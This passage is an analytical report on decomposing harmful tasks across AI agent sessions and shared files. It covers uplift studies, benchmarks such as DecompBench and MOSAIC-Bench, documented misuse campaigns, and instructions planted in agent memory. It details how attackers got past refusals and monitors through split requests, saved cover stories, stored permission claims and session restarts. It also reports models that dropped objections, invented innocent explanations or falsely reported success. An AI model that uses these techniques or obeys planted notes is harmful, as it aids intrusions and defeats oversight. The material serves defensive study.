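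|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

In words, the deployed risk and the reference risk differ by no more than the square root of half the total divergence.

In the proof, answers from separate sessions are independent, so their divergences add up to kΔ. Combining the answers into one plan cannot increase that total, because processing two sets of data in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two distributions being compared.

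With five questions and Δ = 0.02, the deployed risk differs from the reference risk by at most √0.05, or about 0.22. If the reference risk were 0.60, the deployed risk would be between about 0.38 and 0.82. Larger models usually fit their training data more closely, which reduces Δ and lowers this limit. Whether that is good or bad depends on whether the training data contain the scattered ingredients of a harmful plan, so the theorem does not imply that risk rises with model size.

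The theorem's limit also stops being informative quite quickly. With five questions and Δ = 0.4, the limit is 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem rules nothing out once Δ reaches 0.4. Long answers may easily exceed that value, because Δ is the sum of the divergences at each token in an answer. In an answer of 100 tokens, an average divergence of 0.004 per token is enough to reach 0.4, and keeping the gap between the probabilities to 0.22 would require an average of 0.0002.

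Safety training can increase Δ further, because it deliberately moves a model away from the answers in its original training data. The reference model is imaginary, so researchers cannot measure Δ directly for a deployed system. As stated, the theorem covers an attacker who fixes all the questions in advance, but a real attacker can read each answer before choosing the next question. The theorem is best understood as describing how scattered knowledge could become easier to recover, and it can't be used to calculate the risk from any particular model.

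A small experiment supports that description. Liao and colleagues trained tiny models on text that contained the individual facts behind 100 how-to instructions but not the instructions themselves. Wider models gave the missing instructions a higher probability.

### What the attacker could have found anyway

Before blowing up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, a soldier asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, ammunition and the legality of fireworks. Brown and colleagues cite the case as an example of harmful work split into questions that each look benign. A search engine could probably have answered at least some of his questions, so the case is poor evidence that the chatbot made the attack easier.

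Misuse uplift is the extra help an attacker gets compared with some alternative, and its size depends heavily on which alternative researchers choose. Jones and colleagues compared a pair of models with each model alone. Glukhov and colleagues (2024) used what the attacking model already believed as the baseline, and Brown and colleagues used a weak open model. These comparisons are easy to repeat, but a language model is an imperfect stand-in for a person with a search engine and plenty of time. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with the tools people already have.

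Some studies with human participants do make that comparison. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with possible harmful uses, so many may not have needed to disguise or split their questions. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the participants were not getting all the help available.

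Results differ for whole plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared plans that non-experts wrote with and without a model's help for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Some assisted plans received ratings equivalent to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological area. High scores for plans, like those in Liao and colleagues' experiment, therefore don't show that a model helped much.

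The open models an attacker could use without GPT-5 also improve over time. When Brown and colleagues replaced their small attacking model with stronger open ones, GPT-5's answers generally helped less. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% on the biology questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without GPT-5, though its score may have been raised because Qwen3 was one of the models whose agreement determined the correct answers. With help from Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-235B still rose to 85%. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with GPT-5, but it started low because it refused many questions, so much of that gain may come from fewer refusals rather than added knowledge.

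An attacker could still benefit from a commercial service even if their own model is just as capable. Brown and colleagues point out that the provider may have faster hardware, or may have connected its model to tools and private data that the attacker cannot reach.

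## Splitting a harmful task among sessions that share files

When someone splits a question among chatbot conversations, they have to keep the answers and work out how they fit together. An agent can do much of that work. It saves each result in a folder or database, and a later session reads the result and acts on it, so the person may never handle the pieces. In the weekly file, customer records go from a database to a summary to an outside address without anyone copying them by hand.

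Mistakes disrupt an attack more when sessions share files. A person can repair a clumsy answer while reading it, but one wrong value in a saved file can stop every later step. The sessions also combine the pieces on a system that the defender runs, so a company can inspect the shared folder, which it could not do with an attacker's private notes.

### A formal model

Lin and colleagues describe the problem formally. An agent works through a series of sessions, c₁ to c_T. Its context resets between sessions, but the artifact store S carries over. A monitor judges each request qᵢ from O(cᵢ), the part of the current session that it can observe. An attack with a harmful goal G succeeds when both of these conditions hold:

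Accept(qᵢ, O(cᵢ)) = 1 for every i

Compose(S_T) ⊨ G

The monitor accepts every request, yet the contents of the store after the last session together achieve the harmful goal. In the weekly file example, the monitor accepts Monday's request for a summary and Thursday's request to send it. If the store includes the record of sent mail, its final state shows that customer data was sent to an outsider. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes a four-session theft with the same structure, in which each message would pass a check limited to its own session.

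The model is a definition, so it doesn't predict how many harmful goals an attacker could split in this way. It does suggest two defences. A company could widen O so that the monitor also receives earlier sessions or a file's history, or it could examine the store itself. In the experiments, an evaluator examines the store after the attack, but the researchers have already told it what G is. A company's security team would have to recognise the harm without that description.

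### Plain data and commands

The files in this attack carry plain data. The agent keeps doing what its user asked, and the harm comes from what the files contain or where they go. This differs from indirect prompt injection, a better-known attack in which an outsider changes what the agent tries to do by hiding a command in a document.

Training an agent to ignore commands in documents doesn't help when the files contain only plain data, because the agent is following its user's request. But this attacker has to send the final request, whereas someone who plants a command in a file can wait for another user's session to trigger it.

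A saved script can serve as data or as instructions, depending on whether an agent copies it or runs it. A false statement contains no instructions, but it can still change what an agent does. An agent that has learned to distrust instructions in a document may still believe the document's factual claims. In Liao and colleagues' study of tampered skills, attacks that saved false statements completed the full chain across sessions in 61.0% of runs, compared with 49.5% for attacks that saved instructions.

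### Fifty-three tasks and six older models

Lin and colleagues tested their attack on 53 tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents handle simulated banking, travel, Slack messages and office files. They attacked a small team of agents that planned the work, wrote code and ran it. A system rule prohibited the team from revealing any exact data value from its input files.

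A small open model with its refusals removed divided each harmful task into separate requests. The test software wiped the conversation between selected steps but kept the files. An attack counted as successful only if the agents accepted every request and the final files matched the forbidden goal.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three evaluations. In role-play, the attacker asks the model to adopt a persona. Tree of Attacks automatically searches for a single prompt that works.

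| Model | Asked directly | Best other attack | Split across sessions | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 56.6 (Crescendo) | 66.0 | +9.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.6 | 7.6 (Tree of Attacks) | 20.1 | +12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 35.9 (role-play) | 36.9 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2 | 58.4 (Tree of Attacks) | 76.3 | +17.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0 | 19.5 (role-play) | 31.4 | +11.9 |
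| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.4 | 52.8 (Tree of Attacks) | 37.1 | −15.7 |

The paper's headline gain of up to 28.14 percentage points over earlier attacks matches the margin over Crescendo on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where Tree of Attacks was the stronger alternative. Compared with the best alternative for each model, splitting did clearly better on four models, about the same on Gemini 2.0 Flash and clearly worse on Mistral Small. With only 53 tasks, each task accounts for 1.9 points, so the difference on Gemini 2.0 Flash is about half a task.

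Many of the tasks are also not harmful in the ordinary sense, such as finding the highest-rated hotel in Paris or looking up the time of a family reunion in the user's own email. Answering is a violation only because the system rule forbids exact values. A few tasks, such as working out a percentage increase from two numbers in the question, need no private data. The experiment therefore mostly measures whether splitting a task gets an agent to break its operator's rule. Chen found that agents forget company rules much more easily than safety norms learned in training, so these success rates may not carry over to requests that a model would refuse without a special rule.

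When the agents worked as a group, adding a judge agent that could stop the run reduced the split attack's success only from 81.1% to 79.3%. Using GPT-4.1 instead of the small open model to divide the tasks lowered success from 58% to 38%. Even with a margin of about 7 points on each of those two figures, this is no evidence that an attacker needs a powerful model to plan the split.

The paper describes one monitor limited to the current request and another with access to the full record, including file contents, but it reports no comparison of how often attacks succeed under each. The claim that the attack works because the monitor lacks a file's history therefore rests more on the experiment's design than on a measured difference.

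### Judging all the requests together

One remedy is to show a monitor all the requests at once. Lin and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. It flagged 60.37% of Crescendo conversations and 47.17% of split attacks when it received only the final pieces. When the full sequence of split requests was mixed with unrelated benign ones, it flagged 26.42%.

The Crescendo conversations had no added benign requests, so it is fairer to compare 60.37% with 47.17%. By that measure, split requests were somewhat harder to recognise than a gradual escalation, and much of the remaining drop probably came from diluting the split requests with benign ones. This dilution is realistic, since most people's work history includes many unrelated requests.

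The paper gives no false positive rate for the judge. A judge that flagged a quarter of all histories at random would score about as well as GPT-4o-mini did on the mixed requests. The test also used only one weak model, and Brown and colleagues had better results when a stronger model monitored requests over time. The 26.42% figure therefore doesn't establish a limit on what such monitors can do. Lin and colleagues propose lineage tags on each file as a defence, but don't test them in their paper.

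### Harmful tasks designed for splitting

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran a larger test with newer models and plainly harmful tasks. Their benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 tasks in eight categories. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records.

The researchers drew 101 dependency graphs by hand. Each node is a step, and each arrow runs from one step to a later step that needs its output. Software then filled the nodes from a catalogue of 335 ordinary operations, such as querying a database or posting a message, and a language model wrote a description of the whole task. No single step achieves the task's goal. The agents worked with real programs, including a PostgreSQL database, the code platform GitLab and the file-sharing service OwnCloud.

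GPT-4o split each task into three to nine requests, six on average. It had the task description and general information about the environment, as an outside attacker might, but not the graph. The test software cleared the conversation after every request, so work carried over only through changes to files, databases and other services. This imitates a person who uses a different account for each request.

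The whole and split versions of each task both started from a clean environment, so the benchmark compares two ways of asking but doesn't test what happens when an agent refuses a task partway through and a new session finds the files. The table gives percentages of the 253 tasks. A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its requests, and as completed only if the result passed every check.

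| Model | Refused whole | Refused split | Completed whole | Completed split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

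Refusals drop even more steeply when counted per request. GPT-5.6-sol received about six requests in each split task and refused at least one in 16.6% of tasks. If it usually refused only one request in those tasks, it refused about 3% of all requests.

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 refused split tasks more than twice as often as the small models from the same companies, and completed fewer of them. More capable models may be better at noticing something wrong in a fragment. But refusals explain only a minority of the failures. Claude Opus 5 failed to complete 57.3% of split tasks and refused in 14.6%. In the other failures, it attempted the work but didn't finish. Kothamasu and colleagues read records of the runs and attributed this to overthinking. They counted only explicit refusals, so a model that quietly did less than it was asked would look incapable in the results. They also ran the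 larger models only once each, but ran GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder three times each.

An incomplete attack can still do damage. Claude Opus 5 fully completed 42.7% of split tasks but passed 61.9% of the individual checks on them. In 57% of GPT-5-mini's failures that were not refusals, the first error came in the last third of the requests, by which point it might already have copied or altered data. Some errors came from the handover between sessions. In one case, a session misread a reply, passed on the wrong value and reported success, and every later step used that value.

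How much splitting raises completion depends heavily on the task. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three of the models on MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark whose tasks come from collections not designed for splitting. Splitting raised completion by 13 to 21 percentage points on that benchmark, compared with 16 to 68 for the same models on DecompBench. DecompBench is therefore a better guide to harmful tasks that divide cleanly than to harmful tasks in general.

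### Could a weaker model do the same work?

As a baseline, Kothamasu and colleagues gave the unsplit tasks to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed. It didn't refuse any of the tasks but completed none of them, so they are too hard for a weak model working alone. They didn't test that model on the split requests, which are simpler, so the experiment can't show how much an attacker gains from using a strong model once someone has split the tasks.

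The results for open-weight models suggest that an attacker may gain little by using a closed model instead of a good open one. GLM-5.3 completed 53.0% of split tasks, more than GPT-5.6-sol or Claude Opus 5, and anyone with enough hardware can run it without a provider monitoring them. Even Qwen3-Coder-30B, which uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, completed 32.0%. A company's controls on its own databases and files may therefore matter more against an outside attacker than monitoring by a closed model's provider. An employee who has to use the company's agent has less choice of model.

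### Guard models and single requests

DecompBench is a fair test of splitting only if the separate requests look harmless. To check this, Kothamasu and colleagues gave all 1,522 requests to three guard models, without the original task or the neighbouring requests. On average, Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the requests benign, Granite Guardian 4.1 97.0% and Qwen3Guard 96.5%. One human annotator agreed with the guard models on 94.7% to 98.7% of a sample of 150 requests.

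Even if a company blocked every request that one of these guard models flagged, most of the attacks would get through. A rate of 3% is about 46 requests. Even if each belonged to a different task, blocking them would interrupt fewer than one task in five. An attacker could also rewrite a blocked request and try again.

The human agreement suggests that the guard models mostly judged the requests they received correctly, so a better guard model of the same kind would find little more. But the check covered only the wording of requests, not the files that later requests relied on, and some of those files might have revealed the purpose. The paper also doesn't report how the guard models labelled the whole tasks, so part of the 97% could reflect a general weakness at judging instructions to agents.

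### Attacks that stay in one session

Agents also complete harmful chains that they could read from start to finish, so a change of session cannot fully explain why splitting a harmful task works. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 attacks that each take place in one conversation. In one example, an agent compresses an important document, deletes the original as a duplicate and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only copy. The eight models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and several open models, reached the harmful goal within three attempts in an average of 91.2% of cases.

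Lin and colleagues contrast the STAC attack with their own, in which the chain crosses sessions. A monitor that reads the full conversation could in principle catch a STAC attack but would miss theirs.

The 91.2% figure comes from tests in which the agents didn't carry out the early steps themselves. They received a prepared history of those steps, and the attack began with the last one. On a subset of 390 cases, a single request for the final goal, without that history, succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. Agents would therefore have taken most of the final actions even without the earlier steps. GPT-4.1 both designed the attacks and judged their success. In a smaller test on real file and browser tools, where the attacker had to find out what the system contained, the success rate was 35.5%.

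Li and colleagues then told GPT-4.1 to review the whole conversation and weigh harms against benefits before using any tool. This lowered the attack success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%. By the third attempt, the rate had risen to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the defence. Safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks remained more effective, with an attack success rate of 78.1% after three attempts. An agent can still comply with a persistent user even when it has the full history in its context and is told to consider it.

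### Restoring the lost history

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of changing sessions. The researchers gave nine coding agents sets of three routine work tickets that together introduced a security flaw. Each ticket had a new session, but the code repository carried over. Across 199 sets, the agents built a working flaw between 53.3% and 85.9% of the time, and refused only twice across all runs. A program confirmed each flaw by exploiting it, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgment. The researchers kept only sets already shown to be able to produce a flaw, so the rates don't apply to ordinary software work.

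Four of the agents also received each change as a single request. They produced the flaw between 0% and 20.4% of the time. The Claude models mostly refused, while the GPT models mostly wrote a safer version of the code.

Steinberg and Gal then repeated the split version but let the agents keep their conversation from one ticket to the next. Success fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3, 15.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT-5.4. Success rates for the Gemini and Kimi agents hardly changed. They conclude that restoring the history closes about half of the gap between split and single requests, but the share is smaller in their figures. GPT-5.3 succeeded 85.9% of the time with split tickets and 20.4% with a single request, so the 22.6-point fall closes about a third of the 65.5-point gap. For the other three models with both measurements, the share is between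 4% and 26%.

Much of the remaining gap may come from how openly the requests state their purpose. In refusals that the paper quotes, Claude objected that the single request explicitly asked for a vulnerability. The three tickets never mentioned one, so an agent that remembered all three would still have to infer the purpose. DecompBench has the same complication, because only its whole tasks state the harmful goal. Keeping the history helps most when an earlier session contained a warning, a refusal or a stated purpose. If the attacker concealed the purpose from the start, a monitor has to infer it from how the pieces fit together.

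## Saved files in documented attacks

Criminals, spies and propagandists have used saved files to carry harmful work from one session to the next. They made these files for their own agents rather than planting them for other people's. Some files recorded progress, and others contained a false claim that somebody had authorised the work.

### A cover story in an instruction file

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal kept an instruction file that gave Claude Code the same background in every interaction. The file contained attack methods, rules for choosing targets, and a cover story that the user was testing network security under official support contracts.

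If Claude had grown suspicious in one session and stopped, the next session would have reloaded the cover story without the suspicion. Anthropic doesn't report this happening, so it is unclear whether the criminal ever benefited this way.

Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide" and says that Claude still decided how to enter networks, which data to take and how to word the ransom demands. This describes how Claude did the work but doesn't explain why it agreed to do it. A cover story could be the reason the model did not refuse, even if it added little to the planning of the attack.

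Anthropic published simulated versions of the criminal's files instead of the originals. One simulated session summary openly gives extortion as the goal. If the real summaries were similar, Claude kept working with that purpose stated in its context, as agents did with the recognisably malicious projects in JAWS-Bench. But the wording of a simulation is weak evidence of what the real summaries contained.

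### Notes for resuming a campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a larger operation, which came to light three months later. Anthropic attributes it to GTG-1002, its label for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its software used Claude to divide each intrusion into technical tasks for sub-agents, and each task looked legitimate on its own. The software also tracked each attack's progress and collected results from many sessions.

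During the attack, Claude kept structured notes in markdown, a plain-text format, listing the systems it had found, the logins and data it had taken, and the attack's progress. According to Anthropic, the notes let the group resume a campaign after an interruption and pass it between operators. Work continued over several days without anyone reconstructing what had already happened. The group also appears to have handed its access to other teams after the first intrusions achieved their aims.

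Both Claude and its human operators used these records. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while operators approved the important steps. In one example, a stage that took Claude one to four hours needed two to ten minutes of an operator's time. This is practical only if the operator can read a written account of the findings instead of following the session.

Splitting the work conflicts somewhat with keeping full notes, because a file that records a whole attack reveals the attack's purpose to any session that reads it. Anthropic doesn't specify which sessions read the complete notes. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were running defensive tests. A list of captured logins is a normal record of such a test, so the cover story may have mattered more for sessions that read the notes than for sub-agents that never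 did.

Claude's findings were often unreliable. It reported logins that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. If such an error were saved in a file, it could mislead every later session, as a wrong value did in one of the DecompBench runs. Anthropic describes this unreliability as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was judging the models of 2025.

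By September 2026, Anthropic had found many kinds of attacker using saved files to carry work from one agent session to the next. The clearest example in its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. They saved target lists, stolen logins, the state of each intrusion and standing instructions, so a new session could start in the middle of a campaign. The agent could learn how to work from the standing instructions and where the campaign stood from the other files, without a briefing from a person.

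GTG-10007's files also grew more useful over time. One automated process searched for exposed systems, saved the findings to a project memory and used them to widen the next search. Another used a knowledge base about software flaws that the agent had built up. Later sessions therefore had information that the first ones lacked, as well as a record of progress.

People can also coordinate through saved files. Anthropic describes a propaganda operation linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK, whose members used a shared agent platform. The agent's memory files held approved sources, banned words and rules for managing social media accounts, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. One member loaded the movement's founding doctrine for others to reuse. Every workspace followed the same playbook, although the members did not share account infrastructure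 or show visible signs of coordination.

### Work divided among sessions

Few documented cases connect a change of session with weaker safeguards. One that does involves GTG-30006, an Iranian operator who built malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but its safeguards performed less consistently when the operator split the work across later, smaller sessions.

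This matches the direction of the DecompBench results, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the smaller sessions, so the size of the difference is unknown. The operator also used free accounts on Claude's chat service and may have carried the pieces from one session to the next by hand.

A group in northern Yemen divided its work in a similar way while developing guidance software for rockets and missiles. It gave several copies of Claude different jobs, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. According to Anthropic, the group split the work so that no single session would reveal its full intent. The safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all.

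In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the technology company Cisco, published a study of logs and files from computers running coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It found that splitting risky work across sessions and files was one of several methods that had worked for the attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, a news report on the study, adds that some hackers started a new session partway through a task to get past restrictions. Neither source reports how often the method succeeded.

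The most elaborate example in the study is Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran several intrusion campaigns over months. It had more than a dozen agents with narrow roles and 15 numbered playbooks, each with saved instructions for one stage of the work. The instructions were neutrally worded, and no agent had the full objective. The toolkit's operators broke into several organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected.

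With a toolkit of playbooks like Hephaestus, someone can divide the work once and reuse that division, instead of dividing each task afresh as in DecompBench. They can also improve the files after each campaign. Companies hire testers to attack their systems, and those testers use similar toolkits, so finding a set of playbooks doesn't establish that anyone intended a crime.

### Saved claims of permission

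Other attackers in the Talos study used saved text to tell the model that it had permission. One Russian-speaking fraudster wrote in the model's memory that every target was already approved, which removed the need to argue the point again in each new session. Talos considers this more durable than persuading the model within a single conversation, and Sun and colleagues' experiments with handover notes make that plausible.

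A different operator, who collected stolen passwords and access keys, had a settings file listing 121 kinds of command that the agent could run without asking. Unlike a false claim, the list works regardless of what the model believes, because the agent's software applies it. It mostly saved the operator the time of confirming commands they already wanted to run.

Many attackers got the model to cooperate without a saved claim or a split task. According to Talos, it was often enough to tell the model that they owned the equipment, or to describe the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws. In a separate case, Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) reports that Claude first refused to help an attacker targeting Mexican government systems, but cooperated after the attacker repeatedly changed the scenario.

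One of the Talos cases shows that a full history can be of little help. Over five sessions, an operator used a model to build a system for emailing tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the planned message was close to phishing. The operator replied that they were former members of his own website, and the model withdrew its objection. The names of the address files pointed to other companies, but the model made up an innocent explanation. The evidence against the operator's claim was already in the model's context, so restoring a lost session would not have given it anything more useful.

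Saved instructions did not always work. A Spanish-speaking attacker built an agent whose configuration files told it to act as a criminal hacker and gave it methods and standing instructions to follow. The model still resisted when the attacker asked it to look for flaws in an app. The attacker then switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work. In other cases, models asked for written proof of authorisation. Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection overall, but the protection varied a good deal across its own examples.

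Honest security researchers keep similar files. Talos describes an apparently legitimate bug bounty workspace with an instruction file that listed the systems the researcher could test, the ones to leave alone and the payment for each type of flaw. This file was more specific than the fraudster's blanket approval, but a model reading either one cannot tell from the text alone whether the owner of the systems gave permission.

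### Files that outlast a refusal or a ban

A model can refuse after it has finished the useful part of the work. Talos followed an operator who asked a model for a program to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test defences on a home network. The model repeatedly objected as the real purpose became clearer. By then it had delivered the basic tool, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions that could take part in an attack.

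The late refusals still helped somewhat, because the operator knew little about programming and had to persuade the model again each time something needed fixing. A skilled attacker would have depended less on the model's continued help.

Closing an attacker's account also leaves the files in place. Before Anthropic banned the group in Yemen, the group had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform that covered roughly 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on the customer's own computers with local AI models. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the consultant interrupted the engineering work but did not affect the platform.

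### What the files gave investigators

The files that helped attackers continue their work also gave investigators much of their evidence. Talos had no conversations from the operator with the 121 approved commands, so it could not tell whether a model had ever refused or, if one had, what changed its answer. But it could use the instruction file, settings, programs and output to work out what the operation was for, which services it targeted and that the operator probably spoke French. A checkpoint file, which marked where to resume, showed that the operation had reached line 18,222,511 of its target list.

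In an influence operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, a master file gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. It also named senior United Arab Emirates officials as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic linked the operation to the country's government with high confidence. Because the file had to state the mission clearly to keep the sessions consistent, it was also unusually informative to an outsider. In the Mexican case, Oasis Security relied on conversation logs, scan results and a written summary of findings that the attacker had left on a server.

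Model providers and outside investigators tend to miss different evidence. Anthropic can examine requests and answers on its own service but often can't see what happens to the material after it leaves. Talos can examine the files left on an attacker's machine, but others may be missing. In the case of the hijacked televisions, Talos had the conversation but could not recover several text files that the operator had mentioned. A fuller account of how saved work affected later sessions would need both kinds of record from the same operation.

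### How common and how important the files are

These cases show that attackers keep work in files between sessions and, in some detail, how they organise it. They are much weaker evidence of how common the practice is. Anthropic states that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Axios reports that Talos studied people who had exposed their files by accident, so careful attackers are probably missing from its sample. Neither Anthropic nor Talos gives the share of all AI-assisted attacks that relied on saved files.

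Both samples also leave out attacks that nobody noticed. GTG-1002's sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, which suggests that a smaller or slower campaign could have gone undetected. Anthropic can directly see only how Claude is used, and some attackers also used other models. The resale of stolen access to AI accounts hides more, because an attacker's work is then attributed to someone else.

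It is also hard to tell whether the attacks would have succeeded without the files. Attackers usually combined saved notes with cover stories, split tasks and their own technical skill, and no investigator could rerun an attack without the notes. Human hackers kept records long before AI agents existed, and an operator could have pasted a summary into each new session instead. There is fairly strong evidence that saved files made campaigns easier to continue, but weaker evidence that they helped attackers get past refusals. The latter comes mainly from GTG-30006, the hackers who restarted sessions in the middle of a task, and the fraudster's stored approval.

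### Faster and cheaper attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has reached a similar view of AI-assisted attacks in general. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that attackers were using agent toolkits originally designed for authorised testing. The toolkits made attackers faster, more thorough and more persistent at lower cost, but gave them no new capability, and the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new. The attacks were easy to detect because they were noisy, although the agency warned that this could change.

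The NCSC's assessment covers attacks as a whole, not the role of saved files, but it fits the cases in which notes mainly saved labour. Anthropic also found that none of the cyber operations it described in 2026 depended on an entirely novel technique. According to the NCSC, standard security practice can prevent nearly everything it has observed. This helps defenders who can't see an attacker's notes, because a measure such as removing a forgotten password works whether or not the attacker's agent has notes from earlier sessions.

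That assessment describes attacks that have already happened, and it may soon be out of date. The misuse in Anthropic's 2026 cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The more powerful Fable and Mythos models appeared only in one case of illicit copying. A week after its November assessment, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that this warning followed a test in which two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

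## Instructions planted in memory and project files

When an outsider gets text into the memory or project files of someone else's agent, the agent's user is the victim. The planted text can take effect long after the email, web page or software package that carried it is gone.

### Why models follow text in documents

Instructions and outside content reach the model in the same context. Training teaches models to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing outside the model enforces the difference. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with an operating system, which keeps ordinary programs away from its privileged core. An agent has no such barrier inside it, so it can use the user's full authority to act on an idea from a web page. Approval prompts and sandboxes limit the agent's actions but don't control whose text it acts on.

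*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent with memory may save this claim as a user preference and apply it to every later invoice, whereas an agent without memory might leak just one. The saved note may not mention that the claim came from a stranger's email.

A note can change an agent's behaviour without looking like an attack. *ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that reloads its notes at startup. The researchers added a note about including a short risk review in finished work. The agent included one in 14 of 30 tasks, although no user had asked for it. It never included one when the user's request overrode the note, and did so in 4 of 30 tasks when another note discouraged unrequested additions.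 Users can therefore overrule a planted note, but only if they anticipate what it will make the agent do.

### Retrieved documents

Some agents search a collection of documents or past examples and add the best matches to their context. If an attacker gets one item into the collection, that item can reach any later session whose search returns it. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, tampered with the memories or knowledge base that an agent searches. Ma and colleagues note that MINJA, a 2025 attack, could plant such memories just by sending the agent queries. In more recent attacks, the planted text is ordinary content that the agent reads while doing its own work.

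A project's documentation can also carry planted instructions. The Hacker News (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to check a project's security. The project's introductory file recommended a script. The agent ran it, and the script started the attacker's program without a warning or request for approval. The file stays in the project, so later sessions can read the same recommendation.

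### Long-term memory

Yang and colleagues measured how far one planted text can spread across sessions by building 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Each task ran in a new session, but all sessions in a sequence shared one of five open-source memory systems. The planted text appeared once, normally in the first session, and could affect later sessions only through memory.

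The table covers the 93 sequences that kept to one type of task, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. The first column gives the percentage of sequences in which the memory system stored at least part of the planted text. The other columns give percentages of later tasks. For the last column, another model had revised the planted text by trial and error to suit each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Attacker's goal achieved | Goal achieved with revised text |
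|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so the differences between them arose later. In one run the researchers inspected, Graphiti stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left the instruction out. Even when the agent retrieved the text, it carried out the attacker's goal in about a quarter of tasks with the original text, and in fewer with Mem0.

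The planted text also spread, because an agent that acted on it could record the action in new memory notes that repeated the instruction. Later sessions then retrieved these notes along with the original. Several matching notes can make an instruction look like established practice, and the copies remain after the original is deleted.

In longer sequences that mixed types of task, the share of tasks affected by the planted instructions fell over time for every system except Letta, which supplies a core set of notes to every session. When the memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations before the attack, the share was at most 5.3% for any system, and zero for Letta. But Memora's agent still carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45% of those runs, which may be enough for an attacker who needs to steal something only once.

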